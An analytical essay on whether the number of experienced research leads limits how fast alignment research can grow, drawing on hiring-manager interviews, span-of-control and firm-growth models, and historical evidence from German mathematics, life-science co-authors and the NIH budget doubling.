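# Senior supervision as a limit on the growth of alignment research

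## What supervision capacity is, and what it would mean for it to be the limit

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act in line with the goals and intentions of the people who build and use them, including in situations nobody foresaw. Much of the work is experimental. OpenAI's job adverts ask for people to design experiments that test whether a model follows human intentions, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, an October 2026 report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. A sample project in Anthropic's adverts is to train a model to defeat safety techniques and then measure how well the existing defences hold up.

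Alignment research is a young field, and many junior researchers enter it through mentored fellowships, in which they spend some months on a project under an experienced researcher. The main example is MATS, which has grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows, according to BlueDot Impact, another training organisation. Many people who run such programmes or lead alignment teams think the field cannot grow much faster because it has too few experienced researchers to direct and check newcomers' work. If they are right, funding more junior posts or attracting more applicants will achieve little until the number of experienced researchers rises.

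### What a senior researcher does for others

Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model behaves worse when its prompt suggests that nobody will read the output. Someone first has to decide that this question deserves six months, ahead of a dozen others. Then someone has to do the task decomposition, which means splitting the problem into parts that people can work on separately and later combine. One junior researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the hint about readers, another builds the scoring method, and a third runs the models. When the first results show a difference, someone has to ask whether the hint caused it or whether the prompts with the hint were simply longer, order a run to find out, and drop the project if the difference vanishes. Later, someone has to judge which of the three juniors should get a permanent job.

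A research lead is a researcher who can choose questions, split them into tasks and judge the results without supervision. Research taste is the skill of picking promising questions, scoping them well and dropping poor ones early. MATS Research, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, called it perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to develop. Hiring also depends on leads. The interviewees gave more weight to the opinion of a trusted researcher who had worked with a candidate than to credentials or publications.

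Supervision capacity is the amount of other people's research that a field's experienced researchers can direct and review without a loss of quality. It differs from span of control, which is the number of people one supervisor directs. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that some people at OpenAI manage 10 to 20 others and that he believed one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 reports. These figures are spans of control. A manager with 18 reports may check every experiment or may do little more than handle administration, and the number reflects supervision capacity only in the first case.

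A lead's supervision capacity depends roughly on how many hours they can give to other people's work and how many hours each person needs. Suppose a lead has 20 hours a week for this and each junior needs four. The lead can then supervise five juniors. If a colleague takes over scheduling and paperwork, freeing another eight hours, the lead can supervise seven. If the juniors are experienced enough to need only two hours each, the original 20 hours are enough for ten. A field can therefore gain supervision capacity without adding leads. The colleague who frees the lead's time is doing the work of a research manager, someone who supports and coordinates researchers' work without necessarily setting its scientific direction.

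MATS has its own names for the kinds of people a research team needs, and hiring managers in the field now use them widely enough that they are worth learning:

- Connectors create new research agendas, often by turning a theoretical argument about AI risk into something that people can test. Kidd's examples are Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Organisations rarely hire Connectors, he said, because the good ones already have jobs and often lead organisations of their own.
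- Iterators run experiments on existing agendas. They make up most of the field and most of its hiring.
- Amplifiers manage and support other researchers. Kidd said that organisations of 10 to 30 staff want them most, and that they are hard to find because the job takes both a good people manager and someone with research experience.

A Connector is usually a research lead, and so is an Iterator with enough experience and taste, but none of these types matches the role exactly. An Amplifier can add a lot of supervision capacity while someone else picks the questions.

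### A worked example of a binding constraint

An input is the binding constraint if adding more of it would raise output now, while adding more of any other input alone would not. An organisation with two research leads, each able to supervise five people, can take on only ten researchers, even if it has money for twenty besides the leads and a hundred able applicants. Doubling the budget or receiving another hundred applications would not raise that number, but a third lead would raise it by five.

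In symbols, let L be the number of leads, s the number of people each can supervise, M the number of posts the organisation can pay for and A the number of able applicants. The number of people at work, N, is whichever of three quantities is smallest:

N = min(s × L, M, A)

With s = 5, M = 20 and A = 100, the effect of adding another lead or more money depends on how many leads there already are.

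| Leads | People they can supervise | People at work | Added by one more lead | Added by money for five more posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

Once the organisation has four leads, adding another doesn't let it take on more people unless its budget also rises. With exactly four, supervision and money both limit it to twenty people, so it needs both a fifth lead and more money to grow further. With five leads, only money limits it.

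The limit on alignment research may differ between organisations. MATS Research found a scarcity of supervisors at most of the technical organisations it spoke to, but some larger, established ones clearly had room to grow and were held back by internal rules on headcount. The limit can also change over time. If the leading AI companies crashed, money could become the limit at organisations that now have more of it than they can use. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the field's main funders have much of their wealth in AI, and asked how likely it is that these companies lose something like 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted would have guessed that the chance was more than 10 per cent.

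An organisation and the field as a whole can also face different limits at the same time. If one organisation outbids another for a research lead who can supervise five juniors, it can supervise five more and its rival five fewer. Money was the limit for the winning organisation, but spending it did not increase the field's total supervision capacity.

The formula treats its inputs as separate, but in practice they affect each other. Money can bring in more leads if there are people to hire. Salaries like the $350,000 to $500,000 that Segye Ilbo found in Anthropic's advert for alignment researchers might encourage lateral entry by people who are already senior in another field. But other employers also want senior AI researchers. Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that researchers and their backers founded 29 independent AI laboratories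 in two years and raised $23 billion for them. A shortage of leads is a separate constraint only to the extent that higher pay fails to attract more of them in time.

A shortage of supervision is even harder to distinguish from a shortage of able applicants. Kidd reported that hiring managers tell him "We have the money" and a clear need, but that the people who apply are not good enough. He traced this high bar to the work of managing people. Once a team has grown fast, it asks whether each candidate is worth the extra management and can soon take some of it on. A lead with four free hours a week can accept someone whom a lead with one free hour has to refuse. The same rejection can therefore be evidence of either shortage, and the way to tell them apart is to see whether the bar comes down when leads gain time.

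### The other candidates

Five other inputs could be the limit instead.

- Money, if leads had hours to spare and lacked only the salaries to offer. Kidd, in another interview, on the podcast Into AI Safety, agreed that many things that deserve funding do not get it, but thought that part of the reason lay elsewhere.
- Able applicants, if leads had both hours and budgets and still found nobody worth hiring.
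- Founders and organisations, since new researchers need somewhere to work. Kidd said that founders have no clear path of the kind that academia lays out for researchers. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what people in the field had published about hiring, found only anecdotes on whether founders are scarce.
- Operations staff, who handle contracts, pay and recruitment. Zurek puts these among the hardest posts to fill and argues that a good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers.
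- Grantmakers, the people who decide where donations go. Only 30 to 60 of them work on AI safety worldwide, by an estimate that Zurek cites, and they let promising opportunities pass for want of time.

A shortage of grantmakers looks the same as a shortage of money to people whose project gets no grant, even if a foundation has unspent funds. But the remedy is more people whose judgement others trust, much as it is for a shortage of leads.

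### How large the field is and how fast it grows

Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400 full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one). The most detailed public count since then, from September 2025, is about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical work at nearly 70 organisations and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. In spring 2026, Zurek listed a reasonably reliable figure for that year among the things somebody ought to publish.

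The 2025 count covers people at organisations that work on AI safety, a wider field than alignment that includes security firms and groups that test models for dangerous abilities. Its compiler estimated the number at each organisation from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The count leaves out most people who do alignment research at a university or company without the safety label, as well as many Chinese groups. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a member of the centre put the technical staff at about 18. Some errors inflate the count (one version listed the same group twice), but the omissions are probably larger. For technical alignment research in the strict sense, the figures don't support an estimate much more precise than "several hundred people".

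An exponential curve fitted to the technical headcount rises by 21 per cent a year, which doubles the workforce in a little under four years. The compiler assigned each organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is shown with as many safety researchers in 2010 as in 2025. The curve therefore reflects the founding of new organisations but not the growth of existing ones, and it probably understates how fast the field has grown. A similar count in 2022 found about 300 technical people. Growth from 300 to 600 in three years is 26 per cent a year, though part of that increase comes from a longer list of organisations.

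Some teams have grown much faster. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, and that MATS and the non-profit FAR.AI were doubling. Zurek expects research fellowships to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 juniors in 2026, about twice the whole workforce in the 2025 count. Hiring demand for AI safety roles also rose 91 per cent in a year, according to LinkedIn figures reported by Segye Ilbo, though LinkedIn's category includes policy and product safeguards as well as technical research.

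The argument about supervision depends on the number of research leads, but none of these counts separates leads from the people they supervise. If each lead directed five others, 600 technical staff would include 100 leads. Growth of 21 per cent in a year would then require 21 more leads, and a field that doubled yearly, as some of its teams do, would need 100 more in the first year. Whether the field can produce leads that quickly depends on how long a junior takes to become one and how much of the existing leads' time the training takes.

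### Why the bomb and the Moon landing come up

People who want alignment research to grow quickly usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon. Each was a technical programme with one stated goal and a deadline, and each employed well over 100,000 people, only a few of whom could judge the whole project. Their organisers must have found ways to guide many people's work with little senior judgement. Alignment research could use those methods if its work divides into tasks as theirs did, and if its researchers can tell as reliably whether a task has succeeded.

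Two famous successes show what was possible under the conditions of their time, but they cannot supply a success rate. A formal model of an organisation shows what follows from given spans and training times, but somebody still has to find out whether alignment has those spans and training times. Studies of other sciences, such as those measuring what happens to a group's output when it grows or loses a senior member, use data from real careers, though in fields with older methods and clearer standards. Hiring managers in alignment know their own vacancies well, but they cannot know what the people they turned down would have done under a good supervisor. Trials of AI systems doing research bear mainly on how long a shortage of supervisors would last. Such systems would add to supervision capacity if they could judge results reliably, but if they only produced more results, the leads would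 have more to check.

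## Models of how scarce senior judgement limits growth

Twenty research leads who can each direct six people can direct 120 in total. If each of those 120 directs six more, that adds 720 people and brings the organisation to 860, including the leads. That is more than the roughly 600 technical staff in the 2025 count, so in principle twenty good leads could run all of technical AI safety with one layer of supervisors beneath them.

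This calculation assumes that all 120 people in the middle level can supervise. If only 30 can, the bottom level has 180 people instead of 720, and the total drops to 320. Middle-level supervisors don't have to be research leads, since the people above them choose the questions. But they have to notice when an experiment has gone wrong and know which problems to raise with the leads. An apparent shortage of leads may therefore be partly a shortage of middle-level supervisors.

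Spans can also differ between levels. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models an organisation that tries to keep down both its wage bill and the delays in its decisions, and its results favour spans that widen towards the bottom. If the twenty leads directed four people each and those 80 directed nine each, the bottom level would still have 720 people, with 40 fewer supervisors in the middle.

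### What sets a supervisor's span

The span of six is an assumption. The economist Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000) presents a model that derives the span from how often workers get stuck and how long it takes to help them. In the model, workers learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones to a specialist. Training everyone to solve every problem would be wasteful, because each worker would seldom meet any given rare one. *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of the models that followed, describes this arrangement as a way to save experts' time.

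Suppose each worker meets one problem a week and can solve a share F of them. The worker refers the remaining share, 1 − F, to a manager, and each referral costs the manager a fraction h of a week. A manager with n workers then spends n × h × (1 − F) of each week on their questions. The manager runs out of time when this reaches one whole week, so the largest possible span is

n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

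With h = 0.2, a referral takes one day of the manager's five-day week. Workers who solve half their problems need half a day each, so the manager can handle ten of them. Workers who solve 80 per cent need a fifth of a day each, so the manager can handle 25.

| Cost of a referral (h) | Span if workers solve 20% | Span if they solve 50% | Span if they solve 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (half a day) | 12.5 | 20 | 50 |
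| 0.2 (one day) | 6.25 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.5 (two and a half days) | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |

Routine work belongs near the top right of the table. A junior who runs the same tests on every new model keeps meeting the same difficulties and can solve most of them with earlier answers. The lead can deal with the rest quickly because both of them know the set-up. A junior who is designing a test for a kind of deception that nobody has measured before is near the bottom left, because few problems come up twice and the lead has to understand the whole experiment before giving useful advice. Novelty lowers F and raises h, and the span falls from 50 in the top right corner to 2.5 in the bottom left.

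Some evidence from US law firms fits the model. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that more knowledgeable managers in these firms lead larger teams, as the theory predicts. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fitted a version of the model to the earnings and organisation of US lawyers and estimated that working in hierarchies raises the profession's output by at least 30 per cent. That estimate assumes the model's structure is correct, and much legal work recurs from client to client in a way that research does not.

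By the same reasoning, a weak middle level contributes little. If h = 0.2 and workers solve half their problems, a lead can oversee ten workers directly. With supervisors who settle nine-tenths of the problems that reach them, only 5 per cent of all problems reach the lead, who can then oversee 100 workers through ten supervisors. If the supervisors settle only a fifth, 40 per cent of all problems still reach the lead, who can oversee just 12.5 workers.

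In Garicano's model, workers know when they are stuck. Junior researchers often don't, because an experiment can run without errors, give a clean graph and still measure the wrong thing. A lead who can't rely on juniors to report their mistakes has to check finished work as well. If c is the time it takes to check a problem that the junior believes solved, the span becomes 1 / (h(1 − F) + cF). Checking reduces the gain from better juniors. With h = 0.2 and c = 0.1, raising the share of problems they hand in as solved from 50 to 80 per cent increases the span from 6.7 to 8.3, compared with an increase from 10 to 25 without checking.

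### What each extra level costs

Instructions and reports also lose some of their content each time they pass between levels of a hierarchy. Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) uses this loss to explain why firms don't grow without limit. It defines control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. An organisation with five levels has four handovers, so if that fraction is 0.9 at each one, about 0.66 (0.9⁴) of the original intention survives to the bottom level.

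Williamson took the mechanism from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one example, 18 people redrew an owl in turn, each copying the previous sketch, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. In a firm, reports lose detail on the way up and instructions lose it on the way down. A chief who was already fully occupied before an expansion can learn about the new parts only by knowing less about the old ones. Williamson thought this would happen even if everybody wanted the same thing.

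An organisation can still get more done by adding a level, despite control loss. With a span of six and control of 0.9, each new level multiplies the number of people at the bottom by six and their useful work by 5.4. But the wage bill grows faster than the output, so at some size another level costs more than the extra output is worth.

Technical alignment research is small enough that this may not matter much. The hierarchy of 860 people has three levels and two handovers, so with control of 0.9, the 720 people at the bottom do as much work as about 583 people who understood the leads perfectly. With control of 0.6, they would do the work of 259. Low control is easy to imagine in research, where a lead's intention can be subtle. For example, a lead who wants to know whether a model deceives people may receive a careful measurement of how often it makes mistakes.

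Economists disagree about whether the losses must accumulate. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) argued that this depends on how supervision works, and that the depth of a hierarchy doesn't limit growth if employees can't tell when they are being monitored. Marris and Mueller (1980) thought that effective monitoring could correct errors along the way. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) rejects both arguments, objecting to Marris and Mueller that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. This objection works well for a message that people merely pass on, but it is weaker for research, where a junior who understands an experiment's purpose can see that an instruction doesn't serve it and go back to ask, and a lead can skip a level and read the raw results.

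### What it costs to grow quickly

While Williamson was concerned with how large an organisation can get, the economist Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) deals with how fast it can grow. Managers who have worked together inside a firm know its business and one another, and the firm can't hire people who already have that experience. Newcomers gain it by working alongside the existing managers, who have to give up time to settle them in and teach them. Mahoney (2009), *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, summarises Penrose as arguing that a firm becomes less efficient if it expands faster than its people can gain this experience. Once the newcomers have learned the work, the managers have time again and the firm can grow further.

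Economists came to call this limit the Penrose effect (Langlois, 2024, *Edith Penrose*). It restricts absorptive capacity, the amount of new money or staff an organisation can use well in a given period. The lead whose 20 hours a week were enough for five juniors has time for only two newcomers if each needs eight hours. A team that looks full in its first year may have room in its second under the same lead, as its newcomers come to need less supervision.

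Studies of firms have found the pattern Penrose predicted. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (Tan and Mahoney, 2005) found that among Japanese multinationals that had entered US industries, rapid expansion in one period went with slower growth in the next where much of the knowledge was tacit, meaning hard to write down and pass on. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar slowdown among more than 100,000 Dutch firms in the 2010s, confirming an earlier result for 11,525 Swedish firms. The tacit-knowledge case is the closest to alignment, since research taste is also hard to write down. But busy managers are only one explanation for the slowdown. A firm that has just grown may also have used up its best opportunities, and these comparisons don't cleanly separate the two explanations.

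In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Fred Brooks gives the example of a single project that should take three people four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people, but one of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people move the project forward that month. At the end of it, at least seven person-months of work remain, and the five people have one month to do it.

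Brooks concluded that the project would finish as late as if the manager had hired nobody, and he generalised this, "oversimplifying outrageously", as Brooks's Law: adding people to a late software project makes it later. Training alone doesn't produce that result. Five people need 1.4 months for seven person-months of work, while the original three would have needed two months for the six they had left. The rest of the delay comes from redividing the work and from longer testing, for which Brooks gave no figures. He added that training effort rises in proportion to the number of recruits, but the number of pairs who may have to coordinate rises as n(n − 1)/2, so going from three people to five raises it from three to ten.

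This kind of coordination is needed among people who share a task. Alignment teams working on different questions hardly need to talk to each other, so the field can avoid much of the coordination by adding teams, if it has people to lead them. Brooks's *Notes and References* cite an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large single project can increase its staff by 30 per cent a year before the strain damages the informal ties that hold the work together. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, which is far faster. But a small team, unlike the large projects Vyssotsky had in mind, can triple by hiring a handful of people who already know the work.

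### A growth model for research leads

A field's leads train their own successors, so the number of leads limits how quickly new ones can appear. The model below illustrates this with round figures, which are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for alignment research.

Each senior researcher supervises s juniors. Every year a share p of the juniors become senior, and a share d of the seniors leave. If the field has L seniors, it gains p × s × L and loses d × L, so the number of seniors grows at the rate

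g = ps − d

With s = 4, p = 0.1 and d = 0.1, a field with 100 seniors has 400 juniors. Over a year, 40 juniors become senior and 10 seniors leave, so the number of seniors grows by 30, or 30 per cent. The number of juniors grows at the same rate, because each new senior takes on four.

Training takes time, however. If it takes two years, the juniors who qualify today started when the field had fewer seniors to teach them. In a field that grows steadily at rate g, the number of seniors two years ago was today's number multiplied by e^(−2g), where e is about 2.718. The growth rate then has to satisfy

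g = ps·e^(−2g) − d

Because g appears on both sides, one finds it by trial. With g = 0.18, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.70 − 0.1, which is also 0.18. The two-year delay has cut growth from 30 per cent to about 18, and the time in which the field doubles has gone from 2.3 years to 3.9. (These are continuous rates, which compound within the year: a rate of 18 per cent adds about 20 per cent between one January and the next.)

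| Juniors per senior (s) | Share promoted each year (p) | Share of seniors leaving (d) | Growth without delay | Growth with two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 30% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 70% | 32% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10% | 7% |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 30% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20% | 12% |

The first and fifth rows give the same growth because growth depends only on the product of s and p. If leads take on twice as many juniors but give each half the attention, and each junior is then half as likely to become a lead, the workforce gets a one-off boost but the supply of leads grows no faster than before. An organisation that judges itself by the number of juniors it has placed wouldn't notice for years that the supply of leads was growing no faster.

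In the model, if the share of seniors who leave each year rises from 10 to 20 per cent, growth falls from 18 per cent to 12. Brooks's notes cite yearly turnover of 20 per cent on long software projects, but that figure covers all staff who leave a project. In the model, a lead who moves into product work or stops supervising has left the field, but one who moves to another alignment team hasn't.

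The training delay reduces growth most when growth would otherwise be fast. Doubling the share of juniors who qualify adds 40 percentage points to the growth rate if training is instant, but only 14 if it takes two years. If training takes four years, the growth rate in the first row falls to 13 per cent.

### Lateral entry

So far every new senior has come from inside the field. Let m be the number of people who arrive each year already senior in another one. The yearly change in the number of seniors becomes

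new seniors trained in the field − departures + m

Unlike the first two terms, m doesn't depend on how many seniors the field already has, so lateral entry can overcome the limit. Suppose a field with 100 leads trains eight new ones a year and loses ten, so it is shrinking. If ten more leads arrive from outside each year, the field gains eight in the first year instead of losing two. Growth then slows until the field reaches 500 leads, when training and arrivals together equal departures.

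Fast growth requires many more arrivals from outside the field. In the example that grew at 18 per cent, a field with 100 leads gains about 28 from training in a year and loses ten, so it would need about 82 arrivals to double within a year. In a field with 1,000 leads, the same 82 would add only about eight percentage points to growth.

Penrose's argument also applies to these arrivals, since a senior physicist or machine learning researcher has to learn which alignment questions are worth asking and what people have already tried. If each of 82 arrivals took up as much of the existing leads' time as one junior during the first year, 100 leads who can supervise 400 juniors would have time for only 318 that year, and about eight fewer juniors would later become leads. If each arrival needed as much time as four juniors, the leads would have time for only 72 juniors.

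Even then, lateral entry would produce leads with less supervision. With p = 0.1, the field gets one home-grown lead for every ten junior-years of supervision, while the kind of arrival who needs more supervision takes four. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of lateral entry, because juniors also do research while they learn. It also assumes that arrivals become leads. Someone with an excellent record in another field may turn out to have little taste for alignment questions, and existing leads are best placed to notice this early.

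The nearest thing to a test comes from company takeovers, which bring in experienced managers from outside. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that acquisitions slowed a Dutch firm's own growth at first and sped it up two to four years later, whereas the Swedish study had found an immediate benefit. They suspect that the smaller and younger firms in their sample were less able to absorb what they had bought. Moderately related acquisitions helped most, because they brought something new that the buyer could still understand. If careers worked the same way, researchers from neighbouring fields would be the best recruits, though the benefit would take a few years to appear. But a researcher who changes field usually comes alone, without the established team that a takeover brings.

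### What the models take for granted

All these models assume that experienced people's time is scarce, so they can't show that it is the scarce input in alignment. The growth model also assumes that every junior place a lead can offer is filled, which requires enough money and able applicants. If funders paid for only two juniors per lead, s would be 2 and growth would fall to 7 per cent. Someone looking at the resulting figures could easily mistake the shortage of money for a shortage of supervision.

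The models also treat researchers as units that can be added together, which some people in the field dispute. They divide everyone into juniors and seniors, although judgement develops gradually. The growth model holds p fixed whether supervision is good or rushed. Studies of other sciences have tried to measure how much a supervisor's attention affects a junior's later career.

Above all, nobody has published a measurement of p, s or h for alignment research, and the spans that Kidd reported are no substitute. If s lies between 2 and 6 and p between 0.05 and 0.2, with a tenth of seniors leaving each year and a two-year delay, the growth model gives anything from no growth to 42 per cent a year. Its central figure of 18 per cent is close to the 21 per cent a year from a curve fitted to the field's technical headcount, but this is a coincidence that comes from choosing round numbers. Many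 other combinations of s, p and d would produce the same growth, and so could a field that had more leads than it needed and was limited only by funding.

A training programme could estimate p by following everyone in one year's intake and counting how many were leading projects five years later. Estimating s and h would require records of how leads spend their weeks and an independent check on whether the work they approved was sound.

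## What studies of other sciences have measured

The most promising students seek out the best supervisors, so comparing the students of good and poor supervisors reveals little about the effect of supervision. Economists have therefore looked for cases where a science suddenly lost senior people, or gained money, for reasons unrelated to how its research was going.

### Students who lost their professors

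In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most German professors. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the expulsions to measure how professors affect doctoral students. Of the 224 people entitled to teach mathematics at German universities, 41 had lost their posts by the end of 1934. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 and Berlin five of its 13, while Hamburg, Munich and many others lost nobody. The 41 were 18 per cent of the profession but had produced 47 per cent of its output in leading journals, weighted by citations.

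The study covers all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938. It compares how students' careers changed at departments that lost professors with how they changed at departments that didn't. This controls for lasting differences between departments and anything that affected all German students alike. The study measures a department's quality by its professors' average citation record, counting only papers from before the dismissals, so the measure changes only when a professor leaves or arrives. The last column of the table gives the effect of raising that quality by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely departments differ.

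| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 percentage points |
| Work received at least one citation | 29.9% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is large, at a little over half the average. In the previous section's growth model, raising the share of juniors promoted each year by half increases growth from 18 to 26 per cent a year, as much as giving every lead six juniors instead of four.

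The dismissals also left fewer professors for the same number of students, which could have done harm by itself. But some departments lost professors whose records were below the local average, which helps to separate the effect of having fewer professors from the effect of losing good ones. Aachen lost three of its seven professors, and its average quality rose. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that Waldinger ruled out the higher student-teacher ratio as the sole cause of the harm. He concluded that a country should put large doctoral programmes in a few strong universities.

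This seems to count against the idea that supervisors' hours are the scarce resource. However, the ratio in the study includes every mathematics student in the department, and only about 8 per cent of them took a doctorate. Most became schoolteachers. A professor with more students in lectures did not necessarily have less time for doctoral candidates, so the study is much more informative about how good supervisors are than about how many people each can supervise.

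The study's main weakness is that the dismissals had several effects at once. Some students lost a supervisor halfway through a thesis, and nearly all the dismissed professors left the country or lost access to a university's resources, so they could hardly keep helping informally. Students also lost people who could recommend them for jobs. Employers in alignment give such recommendations a lot of weight, so a well-known supervisor might improve a junior's career prospects without improving the junior's research.

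### Colleagues and collaborators

*Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger's later study of the professors who had stayed, covers physics and chemistry as well as mathematics. *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚, 2012), a Japanese review of the study, reports that between 13 and 18 per cent of university researchers lost their posts. Even within one university, one department could lose over half its staff while another lost nobody.

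The remaining professors' output did not fall measurably, even when they had lost very eminent colleagues. Waldinger had expected it to fall, according to Clarivate, which runs the citation database he used. But when they lost a co-author of average quality, a typical physicist's output fell by about 13 per cent and a typical chemist's by 16.5 per cent.

The study may have found no effect because two effects cancelled out. Professors who stayed may have inherited rooms, assistants and funds from those who had gone, which could have offset the harm of losing their colleagues. But the result fits what is known about how established scientists work, since they choose their own questions and can get advice by letter from specialists elsewhere.

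*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measured how a leading scientist's death affected the output of co-authors. It studied 112 leading US life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research, and followed 5,267 of their co-authors at American medical schools. It matched almost every co-author with a scientist of similar age and record who had worked with a similar but living star. After a star's death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8 per cent relative to their matches, with each paper weighted by the standing of its journal. Their output of papers written without the star fell by about 5 per cent. The decline became statistically clear after three or four years, and the co-authors' output never recovered.

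The quarter of co-authors whose work most resembled the star's lost about 12 per cent more than the rest. Co-authors at the star's own institution fared no worse than those elsewhere, and it made no difference whether the star had sat on the committees that award research grants. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that co-authors had lost a source of ideas more than a source of favours, though they could not rule out the star's influence over journal editors.

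The data cover only co-authors with faculty posts, not students, and the paper notes that its results do not measure mentorship. About 8 per cent of the co-authors had trained under the star, and the death affected them no more than the others. They were already established by then, so this may only mean that their training had worked. But the loss was larger for early-career co-authors than for older ones, and undetectable among those who had earned their last degree more than 25 years before.

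The 112 people in the sample also came from an elite that made up about 5 per cent of the profession, and the losses were largest when the most cited of them died, so losing an ordinary senior researcher would probably do less harm. A death can also benefit a field. After 452 eminent life scientists died prematurely, newcomers from outside moved into their subfields, and the resulting papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. A senior researcher can therefore help collaborators by giving them good questions while also discouraging outsiders from pursuing different ones.

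### Why students suffered and colleagues did not

The most likely reason for the contrast in Germany is that doctoral students still need someone to tell them which problems are worth three years of work and when a proof has gone wrong, whereas professors can usually judge both for themselves. If so, senior supervision is most valuable to people at the start of their careers. *Peer Effects in Science* offers a somewhat different explanation: young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their university, so they depend on the people around them.

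The two explanations have different implications for a field that is short of leads. If juniors mainly need direction, a lead has to spend hours with each of them. If they mainly need contacts, conferences, shared offices and introductions could provide part of what they need while taking much less of leads' time. The German results fit either explanation, because students lost both direction and contacts when their professor was dismissed.

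Under either explanation, a senior researcher who moves into alignment from another field may resemble the students in Waldinger's study more than the professors for the first year or so.

### What happened when the money doubled

Between 1998 and 2003 the US government almost doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Adjusted for rising research costs, the increase was 66 per cent. Growth then stopped, and by 2007 the budget was worth about 11 per cent less in real terms than at its peak. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) uses the episode to examine how a sudden increase in money affects a science. Its figures for the NIH's standard grant to an individual scientist's laboratory show where some of the money went.

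| New projects | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Grants awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average grant | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |

From 1997 to 2003 the number of new NIH grants rose by 30 per cent and their average size by 59 per cent, before adjusting for inflation. The NIH therefore put more of the increase in funding into larger projects than into additional ones.

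Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling of the NIH budget raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. The share of the country's scientific articles in biology and medicine did not rise, even though those fields' share of its basic research budget did. A study they cite compared scientists who had narrowly won an NIH grant with scientists who had narrowly missed one, and found that a grant made only a small difference to how much they published. But nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, or whether the papers got better. Freeman and Van Reenen concede that the money may have produced more and better science.

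The episode would be a good test of the supervision argument if the money had brought in juniors while the number of senior scientists stayed the same. One of their graphs suggests this happened, with postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) multiplying while the number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely increased. But they also report that full-time senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13 per cent during the doubling, while postdocs in biology grew by 18 per cent. On those figures, the number of postdocs per senior scientist rose by only about 4 per cent. The larger increase came earlier, from 0.54 postdocs per tenured professor in the life sciences in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999.

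Freeman and Van Reenen blame the speed of the increase, because a field's need for new people depends on how fast it is growing as well as on its size. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 per cent leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 in five years, it has to recruit another 100 a year, so recruitment jumps to 150 and climbs to 170. Once the field reaches 1,500 and stops growing, it needs only 75 recruits a year, and more than half of the places for newcomers disappear.

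In biomedicine, the people who had trained during the funding boom were looking for grants when the success rate fell. About three-quarters of postdocs had found academic jobs in the 1970s, but no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the much larger number in the 2000s could expect a post in academic research. Established scientists also lost time to grant applications. By 2007, researchers submitted about two applications for every new grant they won, compared with 1.7 in 2003. Every extra proposal takes a senior scientist time to write and several colleagues time to review. A funding boom can therefore leave senior scientists with less time to supervise after it ends.

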